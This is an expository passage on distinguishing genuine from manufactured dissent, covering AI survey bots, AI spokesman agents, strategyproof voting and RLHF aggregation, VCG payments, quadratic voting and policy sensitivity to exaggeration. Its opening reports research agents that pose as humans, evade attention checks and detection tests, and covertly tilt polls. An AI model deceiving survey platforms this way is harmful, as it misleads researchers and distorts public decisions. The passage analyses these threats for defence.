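Many cheap surveys recruit whoever signs up online, and those respondents may not be human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys by itself. It had a prompt of about 500 words and a persona with details such as age, income and state, and it remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent. It moved the mouse like a human and typed one key at a time, with typos. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. When asked to do something easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, it nearly always declined.

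A short added instruction could also make the agent favor a political party while still reporting its persona's own party accurately. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 such agents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the race was close. Reversing a 60–40 result in a sample of 1,600 would take more than 320 agents.

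This showed what was possible but did not measure how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat, though one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Human fraud is also common. The researcher Litman found that respondents who looked like bots were often people abroad with little English who wanted the fee, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

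The best measurements so far of AI agents answering online surveys come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. Some tests were useless because AI passed them or humans failed them. Five worked well, and only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of those five. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's MTurk. Prolific's rate was not clearly different from that of the in-person group. Some of the failures could have come from humans who looked up answers or pasted in text.

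Zhang and colleagues also had a designer with full knowledge of the tests build an agent to beat them. None of the tests it attempted caught it. They find this fairly reassuring because the agent cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid $1, so nobody would run it for the money. But an organizer has a different motive. At $6.23 each, Westwood's 52 respondents would cost about $324, a trivial sum to a company with $100 million at stake in a policy. The organizer would still need accounts on the platform, and the survey would have to select those accounts.

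That last obstacle is the one most worth strengthening. If researchers draw home addresses at random and write to the residents, an organizer can't volunteer for the sample, and Westwood thinks such surveys are probably immune. *Public opinion trends in American society* adds that the problem virtually disappears in face-to-face interviews, though many people still refuse to take part. Verifying respondents with eye tracking or other biometrics instead would exclude some of the people the administrator most needs to hear from. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) expect undocumented workers and political minorities to be among the most likely to refuse.

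### AI agents as spokesmen

AI can also speak for people with their consent. Few residents have time to sit on a panel about every policy, but an AI agent could interview them once and then argue on their behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with simulated and real people. Each agent interviewed the person it represented, then joined a text discussion under an alias. Each agent sent one message per round, and another AI, the Policy Writer, revised a draft after each round.

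The agents agreed almost immediately when asked to write a policy statement, so that task was a poor test. Anthis and colleagues therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. They ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the simulated person wanted. If the person wanted a 40–30–20–10 split and the group settled on four equal shares, 20% of the money would have to move to make the budgets identical, so the match would be 80 out of 100.

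Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Influence also varied by model, with Claude Opus 5 having the most and Mistral Large the least. Arguing from logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. Agents that put their person's preferences in numbers gained influence, and those told to exaggerate the numbers gained less than those that reported them accurately. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about exaggeration, but the experiment used simulated people and only one model as Policy Writer, and nobody in it tried to find the most effective exaggeration.

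Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent speak for them in one, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, their average satisfaction was 7.6 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. On a longer questionnaire, the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and participants speaking for themselves, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one said theirs had been "steamrolled," and 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

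This looks more useful to an administrator as a way to frequently consult a random sample of people than as a new channel for protest. If anyone could send an agent, an organizer would send 20,000. Choosing participants at random, giving every agent the same model and message length, and rotating the speaking order would remove most of the advantages the experiment found. The administrator would still have to watch for participants who tell their agents not to compromise.

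Satisfaction also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The study didn't test whether the agents led to better decisions, and an agent has only the information its person gave it. If a resident wrongly believes that a toll has doubled the price of bread, the agent will repeat the mistake in more polished language.

### Measure the harm

Prices, pollution, waiting times and injuries all leave records that don't depend on how many people complain. Claims about what a rule says are even easier to check, because anyone can read the rule. Opponents of the South Coast rules described them as a mandate to give up gas appliances, but the rules let people go on buying gas appliances.

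The claim that the rules would cost $7 billion takes more effort to check. Government Technology reports that they would have affected about 10 million furnaces and water heaters, so the claim comes to about $700 per appliance. An administrator could compare that with a few hundred installers' bills for gas and electric models. The district predicted that the rules would eventually prevent 6 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a day, roughly the output of two gas power plants, and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. Before a policy begins, there is no harm to measure, so the administrator can only test the assumptions behind each side's prediction or try the policy in a small area.

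Once a policy is running, the administrator has to separate its effects from those of everything else that changed. Suppose shops inside a toll zone lose 10% of their sales in the year after the toll begins. If similar shops in a district without a toll lose 8% in the same year, the toll probably accounts for only about two percentage points of the loss. The comparison depends on how closely the districts match, and a new shopping center near one of them would distort it.

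Averages can hide the harm people are complaining about. A city's air may be clean overall but foul on the street beside a depot, so the administrator should measure the air on that street. Hospital figures also leave out injured people who never see a doctor, who may be the poorest.

Somebody also controls the instruments, so the readings can be manipulated. A clinic judged on waiting times can delay starting the clock, and a factory that knows when inspectors measure can run its dirtiest process at night. If the protest is against the administrator's own policy, the administrator shouldn't be the only one taking measurements. Residents could run a few cheap sensors alongside the official ones, since a large discrepancy would at least show that somebody needed to investigate.

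### When a sincere crowd blames the wrong cause

Sales at the shops in the toll zone fell after the toll began, and the shopkeepers naturally concluded that the toll was the cause. They need not be lying or exaggerating. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler model such political stories as *narratives*, which are claims about what causes a public outcome. People judge a narrative by how closely the supposed cause has correlated with the outcome in the past, so they can believe a false narrative on the basis of true facts.

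Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2022), in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, extend the model to a society of several groups. In their main example, one coalition never taxes wealth, so inequality tends to rise when it governs. A rival can then promise to reduce inequality by keeping that coalition out of power, without proposing the unpopular tax itself. In the model, a group's support for a platform, which includes protests and petitions as well as votes, is

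support = belief that the platform will work × how much the group likes its policy

Suppose that a wealth tax stops inequality from rising 80% of the time and that nothing else does. Governments without the blamed coalition have taxed wealth in half their terms, so inequality has stopped rising in 40% of those terms. A group rates having no tax at 10 and having the tax at 3. A campaign to "keep them out" that also promises no tax gets support of 0.4 × 10 = 4, although it has no real chance of stopping inequality from rising. An honest campaign for the tax gets 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The false story draws the bigger crowd because people can keep the policy they like and still expect inequality to stop rising.

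The story also depends on other governments taxing wealth, which is unnecessary according to the story. If they taxed wealth in only 30% of their terms, the record would be worse, and the two campaigns would draw equal support.

Eliaz and colleagues assume that policy is the only true cause of the outcome, which makes false narratives easy to identify. Real causes are messier, and the model doesn't show how often protesters get them wrong. It does show why the other checks can't catch the mistake. Everyone in this crowd is real, distinct and sincere. They may have made up their minds separately from the same misleading record, and a random survey would find the same belief among people who stayed at home.

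An administrator that finds such a mistake should reject the proposed remedy but still take the complaint seriously. The shopkeepers have lost a tenth of their sales, whatever the cause. Removing the toll would recover perhaps a fifth of that loss, and looking for the cause of the rest might help them much more.

### Grievances that leave no record

Some harms don't appear in any measurement. A benefits office could start searching applicants' bags, with guards who are rude about it, without changing waiting times, injuring anyone or reducing any payments. The administrator could count the searches and check whether the guards single out one ethnic group, but those figures wouldn't record what it is like to have a stranger hold up your underwear in a queue. People can object for similar reasons to the removal of a memorial, or to officials making decisions about them without asking.

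If the administrator accepted only grievances it could measure, it would treat all of these people as mistaken. It would also favor companies, which keep records of their losses.

Evidence of an indignity has to come from the people who suffered it, but it doesn't have to come through an organizer. The administrator could have an independent interviewer speak privately to a random sample of everyone who passed through the benefits office that month, including those who never complained. Sincere people can hardly be wrong about whether they felt humiliated, as they can be about the causes of inequality. They can still overstate how much it hurt, and no instrument would detect the exaggeration.

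## Combine reports so that exaggeration does not pay

No instrument can show whether people who are searched at the benefits office are overstating their humiliation. But the administrator chooses the rule for combining their reports, and under some rules people gain nothing by overstating. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a better outcome by misreporting what they want.

### The average and the median

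Suppose five groups of equal size want a city to spend 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 million dollars a year on flood defenses. If everyone is honest and the administrator takes the average, it spends 5. The group that wants 8 can raise the average to 7 by asking for 18, or to 8 by asking for 23.

The other groups can do the same. If requests must lie between 0 and 20, the groups that want 2, 4 and 5 ask for 0, the group that wants 8 asks for 20, and the group that wants 6 asks for 10. The average is then 6. All five groups have misstated what they want, and none can get a better result by changing its request.

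If the administrator takes the median, or middle request, it also spends 5 when everyone is honest, and still does when the last group asks for 18. With the other requests at 2, 4, 5 and 6, the last group can only move the median between 4 and 5. It prefers 5, which it gets by telling the truth. The group that wants 2 can change spending only by raising it, and the group that wants 5 already has it.

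Teaming up doesn't help either. The groups that want more than 5 are already asking for more than 5. To raise the median, they would need a group that wants 5 or less to ask for more than 5, and that group would be worse off unless somebody paid it.

The argument works when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favorite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that the median is then nearly the only option. He considered rules that ask people only for their favorite level, treat everyone alike and never choose a level when everybody would prefer another. Every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the requests combined with some fixed ballots. The designer fills in these ballots beforehand, and there must be fewer of them than voters.

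The fixed ballots let a designer favor caution, much as virtual votes for the status quo do in a count that may contain fake identities. With three fixed ballots at 0 and one at 20, the five groups would get 4 instead of 5. With all four at 0, they would get 2, the lowest request. No group gains by lying in either case.

Not all preferences are single-peaked. If the figures were school budgets, the last group might most want a budget of 8, which would fund excellent public schools, but prefer 4 to 5, because at either level it would pay for private schools and want lower taxes. This group gains by lying, since honestly asking for 8 produces 5 while asking for 2 produces 4.

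### What the median ignores

The median does not reflect how strongly anyone is affected. Suppose that the group wanting 8 lives on the flood plain. Each million dollars above or below a group's favorite level reduces welfare by 1 unit for each of the other four groups and by 10 units for the flood-plain group. At the median of 5, the other groups lose 3, 1, 0 and 1, and the flood-plain group loses 30, for a total of 35. At 8, the others would lose 6, 4, 3 and 2, and the flood-plain group would lose nothing, for a total of 15.

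Averaging honest requests would give the same wrong answer, 5. Exaggeration would correct it here, because the flood-plain group could get 8 by asking for 23. But requests carry no penalty, so a group that only slightly preferred 8 to 5 would also ask for 23, and the administrator couldn't tell the two groups apart.

### Why no voting rule solves the problem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this difficulty extends far beyond averages. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when a rule leaves nothing to chance and can produce at least three outcomes, and people may rank those outcomes in any order. Under such a rule, either one particular person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by lying.

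In a hypothetical vote, 100 residents choose whether to abolish, halve or keep a toll, and the option with the most votes wins. Forty want to abolish it, 35 to halve it and 25 to keep it. If everyone votes honestly, the toll is abolished. But if the 25 would rather halve the toll than lose it, they can vote for halving, which then wins by 60 to 40. A different voting rule might remove this opportunity to gain by voting dishonestly, but it would create another in a different situation.

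The theorem shows that opportunities to gain by lying exist, not that people will often find them. To gain by lying, the 25 residents have to know roughly how everyone else will vote, and an administrator that published a running total would give them that information.

The theorem does not apply when there are only two outcomes. A majority vote between them is strategyproof, but whoever picks the two options then has much of the power. An administrator can also use the median report on questions where preferences are single-peaked, or use randomness or payments.

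### One dishonest participant

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train systems on people's opinions. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from an AI model. Software uses these comparisons to estimate what people value, and the developer trains the model to provide it. An administrator could learn about policies the same way, by asking residents to compare pairs of plans.

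*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when participants answer strategically. One of its examples can be restated as a choice between two city plans. Plan A provides half a unit of bus service and half a unit of parks, while plan B provides three quarters of a unit of bus service and no parks. One resident cares only about buses and another only about parks. Plan A is worth 1/2 to each of them, or 1 in total, and plan B is worth 3/4 to the first resident and nothing to the second. If both answer honestly, a method that maximizes total welfare picks plan A.

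Now the bus lover pretends to dislike parks as much as they like buses. Plan A appears worth nothing to them, so its apparent total falls to 1/2. Plan B's total is still 3/4, so the method picks plan B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the damage can be far worse, with a single strategic participant destroying nearly all the welfare that an existing method could have achieved. Suppose that plan A would benefit 100 residents, while plan B would slightly benefit one other resident and be worth almost nothing to anybody else. Plan B also includes a large statue that nobody cares about. The method allows a person to claim a preference up to 100 times as strong as a typical resident's. The resident who prefers plan B claims to adore the statue at the maximum strength, just outweighs the other 100 people, and gets plan B.

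The example depends on the gap between what people typically feel and what the method lets them claim. A tighter cap would prevent it, but would also reduce the claims of anyone who really felt 100 times as strongly as their neighbors.

### The price of making lies useless

A designer could accept only strategyproof methods, but this can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* participants can achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, or 0.1% with 1,000 participants.

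For example, suppose 20 neighborhoods can have one new public building between them. Each most wants its own swimming pool, which is worth 1 to that neighborhood and nothing to the others. Each also values a central hospital at just under 1, so the hospital is worth nearly 20 in total, while any pool is worth 1. If the same neighborhood always decides, it builds itself a pool. Choosing the deciding neighborhood by lot also produces a pool every time, even though every neighborhood values the hospital almost as much as its own pool.

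Allowing rules to use chance adds few possibilities. Gibbard later proved that when people can rank outcomes in any order, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of two kinds of rule. In one, a single person decides, and in the other, the outcome is always one of two options fixed in advance. The second kind helps only if the hospital is one of those two options, which is unlikely when the city has many possible shared projects.

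The 1/*k* figure is a worst-case limit, not a forecast. If every neighborhood wanted the hospital most, any one of them would choose it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the limit under added assumptions. It estimates each participant's preferences separately, takes the median strength of preference for each feature of a policy, and then picks the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians. If the estimates matched exactly what each person reported, nobody could gain by lying. In practice they come from a limited number of comparisons, and their errors leave some room for manipulation. The bound on what a liar can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from each person.

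One assumption is that the administrator can set each feature of a policy independently of the others. Each feature then effectively goes to a majority vote, and the bus lover has no reason to lie about parks. A city with a fixed budget doesn't meet this assumption, because money spent on buses can't be spent on parks. The comparisons also have to cover the whole range of possible policies, including bad ones, since a liar might be steering toward any of them.

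As more people take part, the method approaches the best policy only if the median preference is close to the average one. If a toll ruins 300 shopkeepers and slightly pleases everyone else in a city of a million, the median resident is slightly pleased, and collecting more opinions won't change that.

### Voting on each question, or drawing lots

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and studied strategyproof rules directly. Under their general test, a rule is strategyproof if it in effect offers each person a menu of outcomes that their own report can't change and picks their favorite from it. The median passes because the flood-plain group's menu ran from 4 to 5, and the group got 5, the closest to the 8 it wanted. The average fails because the group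 could have got 8, but only by exaggerating.

One family of rules that passes is *voting by issues*. An AI system faces a long series of choices between two options, and each choice is based only on which option each person prefers. More support for an option can never make the system less likely to choose it. People can't exaggerate how much they care because the system doesn't collect that information.

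This works because each comparison is itself a decision. If the administrator instead used the comparisons to pick one policy from many, residents could again gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this risk in standard RLHF, which can act like a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Under such a rule, a resident can help their favorite by claiming to prefer terrible options to its strongest rival.

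Another rule in the family is *random dictatorship*, in which the administrator picks a resident by lot and does what that resident wants. Residents gain nothing by lying, because their answer matters only if they are picked, and then they get what they asked for. A group with 30% of the residents gets its way about 30% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single AI model that answers somewhat randomly can give each resident the same welfare on average as the lottery would, or come as close to it as the designer likes.

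But 300 shopkeepers in a city of a million would win only 0.03% of the draws. Suppose the toll costs each of them $10,000 and is worth $1 to each of the other 999,700 residents. Keeping it would cost the shopkeepers $3 million and gain the other residents about $1 million, yet a random dictator would nearly always keep it. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no upper limit on the loss that arises when a small group feels very strongly about something and most people lean slightly the other way.

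They also tested random dictatorship on real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot responses. It lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because the damaging pattern didn't arise in any of the four datasets. This is less reassuring for protest than for the kinds of judgment they studied. A person deciding which of two strangers should receive a kidney has little at stake, whereas protesters are often the small group with a lot to lose.

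Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another rule that would protect such a group. It maximizes total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a minimum. In the chatbot data on 2,387 people, both random dictatorship and simply maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a higher minimum lowered it more. However, this rule depends on how much people say they gain or lose, so they can again benefit from exaggerating. It would suit an administrator that could check claimed losses against rents, receipts or medical records.

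### Limit how far one person can move the result

The rules so far assume that everyone has an opinion on every question, but most residents have never heard of most policies. If only one person has rated an obscure parking rule, that person's rating is the median.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, deal with this by giving each person a maximum influence, L. Removing any one person from the vote can never change the result by more than L. One of their rules, a *regularized median*, chooses the score z that minimizes

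z² / (2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each report

Each report pulls the score toward itself with a force of 1, however far away it is. The rule's first term pulls the score back toward zero like a spring, with a force of z/L. If n people report 10 and nobody else reports anything, the score stops where z/L equals n, so it reaches nL, up to a maximum of 10.

With L = 1, one person who reports 10 moves the score to 1, five people move it to 5, and ten people move it to 10. With L = 0.1, it takes 100 people to move the score to 10. A lone complainant who reported 1,000 instead of 10 would move the score no further.

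A set of F fake participants can move the score by at most F × L in either direction. If ten residents report a harm of 10 and L is 1, four fakes reporting 0 lower the score to 6, and ten lower it to 0. If 20 residents reported the same harm, the ten fakes would have no effect.

The table applies this to the 300 ruined shopkeepers, again assuming that nobody else reports. The prices are the 49 cents per copied name from the net neutrality campaign and the $30 that fraudsters asked for an iris scan.

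| Influence limit L | Fakes needed to reach 10 | Cost with copied names | Cost with iris scans | Score 300 shopkeepers reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $4.90 | $300 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | $49 | $3,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | $490 | $30,000 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | $4,900 | $300,000 | 0.3 |

**A limit that weakens each fake voice weakens each real one by the same amount.** This harms small groups with a serious grievance, because they can't make up for the lost influence with numbers. At the lowest limit in the table, the shopkeepers have almost no influence, while a company with $100 million at stake could still afford the iris scans.

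A stricter identity check is therefore usually a better first step than lowering L. It raises the organizer's costs without reducing the shopkeepers' score, provided all the shopkeepers can pass it.

Allouah and colleagues also adjust for differences in how people use a scale. Some residents give minor inconveniences high scores, while others would give a burst water main a 4. Their full system compares people who have scored the same issues and rescales everyone's answers to make them comparable. A habitual exaggerator then gains little by scoring everything high. But the system can't distinguish a habitual exaggerator from someone whose life really is worse in every respect, so it would scale down that person's answers too.

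### Make people pay for their effect on others

Economists have a way to count intensity without rewarding exaggeration, which is to charge for influence. The best-known version is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Everybody states what each outcome is worth to them in money, and the administrator picks the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays

the others' total without you − the others' total with you

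The first quantity is the most the others could have had if you had stayed away, and the second is what they get now.

Suppose that scrapping a toll is worth $40,000 to drivers and $50,000 to shopkeepers, and keeping it is worth $70,000 to residents who like the cleaner air. The administrator scraps it because $90,000 is more than $70,000. Without the shopkeepers, the toll would have stayed, and the other two groups would have had a combined benefit of $70,000. With the toll scrapped, their combined benefit is the drivers' $40,000, so the shopkeepers pay the $30,000 difference. By the same reasoning, the drivers pay $20,000. The residents pay nothing because they didn't change the outcome.

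If the shopkeepers claimed $500,000, they would still pay $30,000 and get the same result. If the residents claimed $100,000, they would keep the toll, but they would have to pay the $90,000 it cost the others, though it was worth only $70,000 to them. Each group, acting alone, does best by reporting honestly.

Honest reporting stops being the best policy when groups work together. Suppose that scrapping the toll is really worth $20,000 each to drivers and shopkeepers, so the administrator ought to keep it, but the two groups agree to claim $1 million each. The toll goes. Either claim alone would have been enough, so neither group changed the outcome and neither pays anything. One organizer with two fake identities could do the same. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that VCG is vulnerable to collusion and fake identities. So the mechanism handles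 exaggeration by lone participants well but is vulnerable to the organizations most likely to manufacture protest.

Another difficulty is that VCG measures what people would pay, which depends on their wealth. A shopkeeper facing bankruptcy might raise $5,000 to save the shop, while a company could offer a hundred times that to avoid a minor nuisance. The administrator would conclude that the nuisance mattered more.

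The money also has to go somewhere. An administrator that kept it would profit from proposing policies that people would pay to stop.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines training rules with payment rules so that participants have a reason to report their preferences truthfully. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking people to state how much they like each possible answer as a share of 100%, and imposing costs that make an honest statement their best choice. A developer could impose such costs by adjusting the fees of the people it hires, but the administrator doesn't pay residents, so it would have to bill them. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments in their method because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

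### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is a simpler way to charge for influence. Each person can buy as many votes as they like, and v votes cost v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten cost 100.

The square makes each additional vote more expensive than the last, at roughly 2v credits. It is worth buying votes until the next one costs more than it is likely to achieve. If a decision is worth u credits to somebody, and they think that one more vote has a chance q of changing it, they stop when

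2v = u × q, so v = u × q / 2

If everybody has the same idea of q, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to how much they care. Somebody with ten times as much at stake buys ten times as many votes and pays 100 times as much. People can still exaggerate, but it is expensive because doubling their votes quadruples what they pay.

In principle, this protects the shopkeepers. With $10,000 at stake, each would buy 10,000 times as many votes as a resident with $1 at stake, so all 300 together would outvote everyone else by about three to one.

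But that requires the other 999,700 residents to each buy only a tiny fraction of a vote. People often vote out of duty or enjoyment, not because they have calculated their chance of changing the result. If each of those residents bought one vote to keep the toll, each shopkeeper would need more than 3,300 votes to win, at a cost of over 11 million credits.

When credits cost money, richer people still have more influence, though less than if every vote had the same price. Someone who spends 100 times as much gets ten times as many votes. The usual remedy is to give everyone the same number of free credits to spread over many issues. With 100 credits each, a shopkeeper can cast at most ten votes on the toll. All 300 shopkeepers together can cast at most 3,000, so they lose if just over 0.3% of the other residents cast one vote each against them.

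An equal allowance also means that the votes show which issues matter most to each person, but not whose problems are worse. A resident who cares only about the color of the new buses can spend all 100 credits on it, just as someone about to lose their home can spend all 100 on that. A person facing several serious harms has to divide their credits between them. The method is therefore reasonable for setting priorities, such as which of 20 road repairs to do first, but poor for detecting that a policy is ruining someone.

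Fake identities are especially valuable under quadratic voting, as they are in Chandra and colleagues' token scheme, because the same credits buy more votes when they are split among several names. Real people can exploit this too. A company could give its employees credits and tell them how to vote, or friends could vote for each other's causes, since the first votes on each issue take the fewest credits. Like VCG, the rule is designed for individuals who act separately, but protesters usually act as a group.

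### Should anyone pay to complain?

Some people will object to any charge, whatever the formula. In the VCG example, the shopkeepers had to pay $30,000 to stop a policy that was hurting them. If a government's policy is doing people an injustice, it seems wrong to make them pay to end it, and worse if the price depends on how much others benefit from the policy. The poor would also learn to keep quiet, so the administrator would stop hearing from many of the people it most needs to hear from.

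The best reply is that protest has always required some sacrifice. Marchers give up an afternoon, lose wages and sometimes risk arrest, which is partly why a large march is more impressive than a large pile of form letters. These burdens are unfair too, since giving up an afternoon is harder for a cleaner on hourly pay than for a retired homeowner. Giving everyone the same number of credits and charging them for protest in those credits could be fairer, and it would restore some of the information lost when AI made letters almost effortless to write.

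This is a fair defense of credits for choosing among priorities. It is much weaker for serious harm, where the administrator needs to know how badly people are affected and credits can't show that. For homes on a flood plain, the administrator can check maps and past insurance claims instead of asking people to bid. The humiliated applicants at the benefits office have no such records. A small allowance of credits might show that they care more about the searches than about the length of the queue, but somebody would still have to listen to both them and the shopkeepers and judge how the applicants' distress compares with the shopkeepers' losses.

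## Decide how far policy should move in response to dissent

After the administrator combines people's reports into an estimate of how strongly they object, it must decide how far policy should follow that estimate. Limiting each person's influence restricts how much one person can add to the estimate, while the sensitivity of policy, β, determines how much the estimate changes the decision and therefore how much anyone gains by inflating it.

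In Frankel and Kartik's model, people exaggerate in response to β, so the best β is lower than the data alone would justify. The model fits protest well because protesters know that the decision depends on what they show.

### How much a group exaggerates

Suppose a city charges a road toll in many districts, and the administrator decides how much to cut it in each one. A district's true grievance, η, is the cut in dollars that would be right for it. Its observed dissent, x, uses the same scale, so a district that doesn't exaggerate has x equal to η. Its ability to inflate dissent, γ, might come from a mailing list or a paid organizer. Finally, m is how easily anyone can inflate dissent, and cheap AI letters raise it for everybody. The model is

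x = η + mβγ

The second term comes from weighing costs against benefits. Each extra dollar of apparent grievance lowers the toll by β dollars. Suppose that inflating dissent by b dollars costs the district b²/(2mγ). The marginal cost is then b/(mγ), which rises with b, and the district stops when it equals β, at b = mβγ. If the administrator halves β, every district exaggerates half as much. Setting β to zero would end the exaggeration, but it would also stop dissent from having any effect.

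The administrator sets each cut at βx plus a constant, which corrects for the average amount of exaggeration.

### Exaggeration the administrator can subtract

Suppose m is 1, the average district deserves a cut of $3, and every district has the same γ of 2. With β = 1, each district inflates its dissent by $2. One that deserves $3 appears to deserve $5, and one that deserves $4 appears to deserve $6. The administrator subtracts $2 from each and recovers the correct amounts. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) also finds, in a model with several kinds of evidence, that the decision-maker can anticipate and remove the distortion if everyone has the same ability to distort the evidence.

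Now suppose that γ still averages 2 but is 3 in a district with a professional organizer and 1 in a district with no residents' association. Both districts deserve $3, but they appear to deserve $6 and $4. After subtracting the average of $2, the administrator gives them $4 and $2. It can't correct this by examining the dissent more closely, because the organized district looks the same as one that deserves $4 and has an average γ.

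A district that never exaggerates does even worse. The administrator deducts $2 that the district never added and cuts its toll by only $1. Honest groups are therefore worse off because other groups exaggerate, even when the administrator has the average exactly right.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes how, as people gain more from a higher signal, the signal reveals more about their ability to game it and less about what they would have done otherwise. An administrator that is very responsive to protest would therefore mainly learn which districts have good organizers.

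### The best sensitivity

The constant takes care of the averages, so let η and γ now stand for how far a district is from the average. The error in its toll cut is

β(η + mβγ) − η = −(1 − β)η + mβ²γ

The first part is the under-response, since policy moves only a fraction β of the way it should. The second part is the uneven exaggeration, which contains β twice because a higher β makes districts exaggerate more and also increases the effect of each exaggerated dollar on policy.

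If η and γ are uncorrelated and the variance of η is 1, the average squared error is

loss = (1 − β)² + k²β⁴

Here k is m times the standard deviation of γ, divided by the standard deviation of η. It compares how unevenly groups would exaggerate under full response with how much their real grievances differ. The loss is smallest when

2k²β³ + β = 1

| Rule | β when k = 1 | Loss | β when k = 3 | Loss |
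|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore dissent | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Respond fully | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 9.00 |
| Re-estimate until rule and data agree | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Optimum | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

When k is 1, responding fully is as bad as ignoring dissent, and when k is 3, it is nine times as bad.

The third row describes an administrator that learns from its mistakes. Suppose k is 1 and the administrator starts with full response (β = 1). After a year it audits some districts, finds out what cut each deserved, and fits the line that best predicts this from the observed dissent. Half of the variation in dissent came from exaggeration, so the best slope is 0.5, and the administrator adopts that as its new β. Districts then exaggerate less, and the next audit gives 0.8. Later audits give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and β settles at 0.68. Each new value is 1/(1 + k²β²), where β is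 the previous value.

Most of the improvement comes from noticing the exaggeration at all, which reduces the loss from 1.00 to 0.32. Reaching the optimum reduces it by only about another 9%.

The optimal β, 0.59, is lower than the 0.68 that the data support because districts exaggerate less when β is lower. At 0.68, the administrator makes the best possible use of the dissent it sees, and the whole loss of 0.32 comes from what exaggeration has hidden. At 0.59, less is hidden, and that part of the loss falls to 0.26. The administrator then makes slightly less than the best use of what it sees, which adds 0.03 to the loss, for a total of 0.29.

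Setting β slightly below the re-estimation point always helps in this model. The administrator makes the best use of its data at that point, so a small reduction does almost no harm, while exaggeration falls roughly in proportion to the reduction. Lowering β from 0.68 to 0.67 gains about 0.006 from better information and loses about 0.0004 from using it less well.

Knowing more about the organizers can help more than choosing β perfectly. Suppose the administrator could predict three quarters of the variance in γ from its list of who owns mailing lists and who pays for campaigns. It could then subtract a different amount for each district, and k would fall from 1 to 0.5. The best β would rise to 0.77, so policy would respond more strongly to dissent in every district, and the loss would fall from 0.29 to 0.14.

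### When weak grievances have strong organizers

We have so far assumed that a district's ability to exaggerate is unrelated to its grievance. In practice, a company that would find a rule mildly inconvenient may have a public affairs department, while the people searched at the benefits office have nobody to publicize their complaint. Frankel and Kartik allow for this with a correlation, ρ, between η and γ, which adds −2ρk(1 − β)β² to the loss. The table shows the results for k = 1.

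| Correlation between grievance and ability to inflate | Best β | Loss | Re-estimation β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (strong grievances have strong organizers) | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 (weak grievances have strong organizers) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

If grievance and organizing strength are positively correlated, exaggeration partly makes up for the administrator's under-response, because the districts that deserve more also exaggerate more. The loss nearly triples when the correlation is negative, and re-estimation goes wrong. Mildly affected districts inflate their dissent toward the level of badly affected ones, which makes the districts look more alike than they are. When the administrator fits a line to this data, each remaining dollar of difference in dissent appears to represent a larger difference in real grievance. The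 administrator therefore raises β, which encourages the strong organizers to exaggerate even more.

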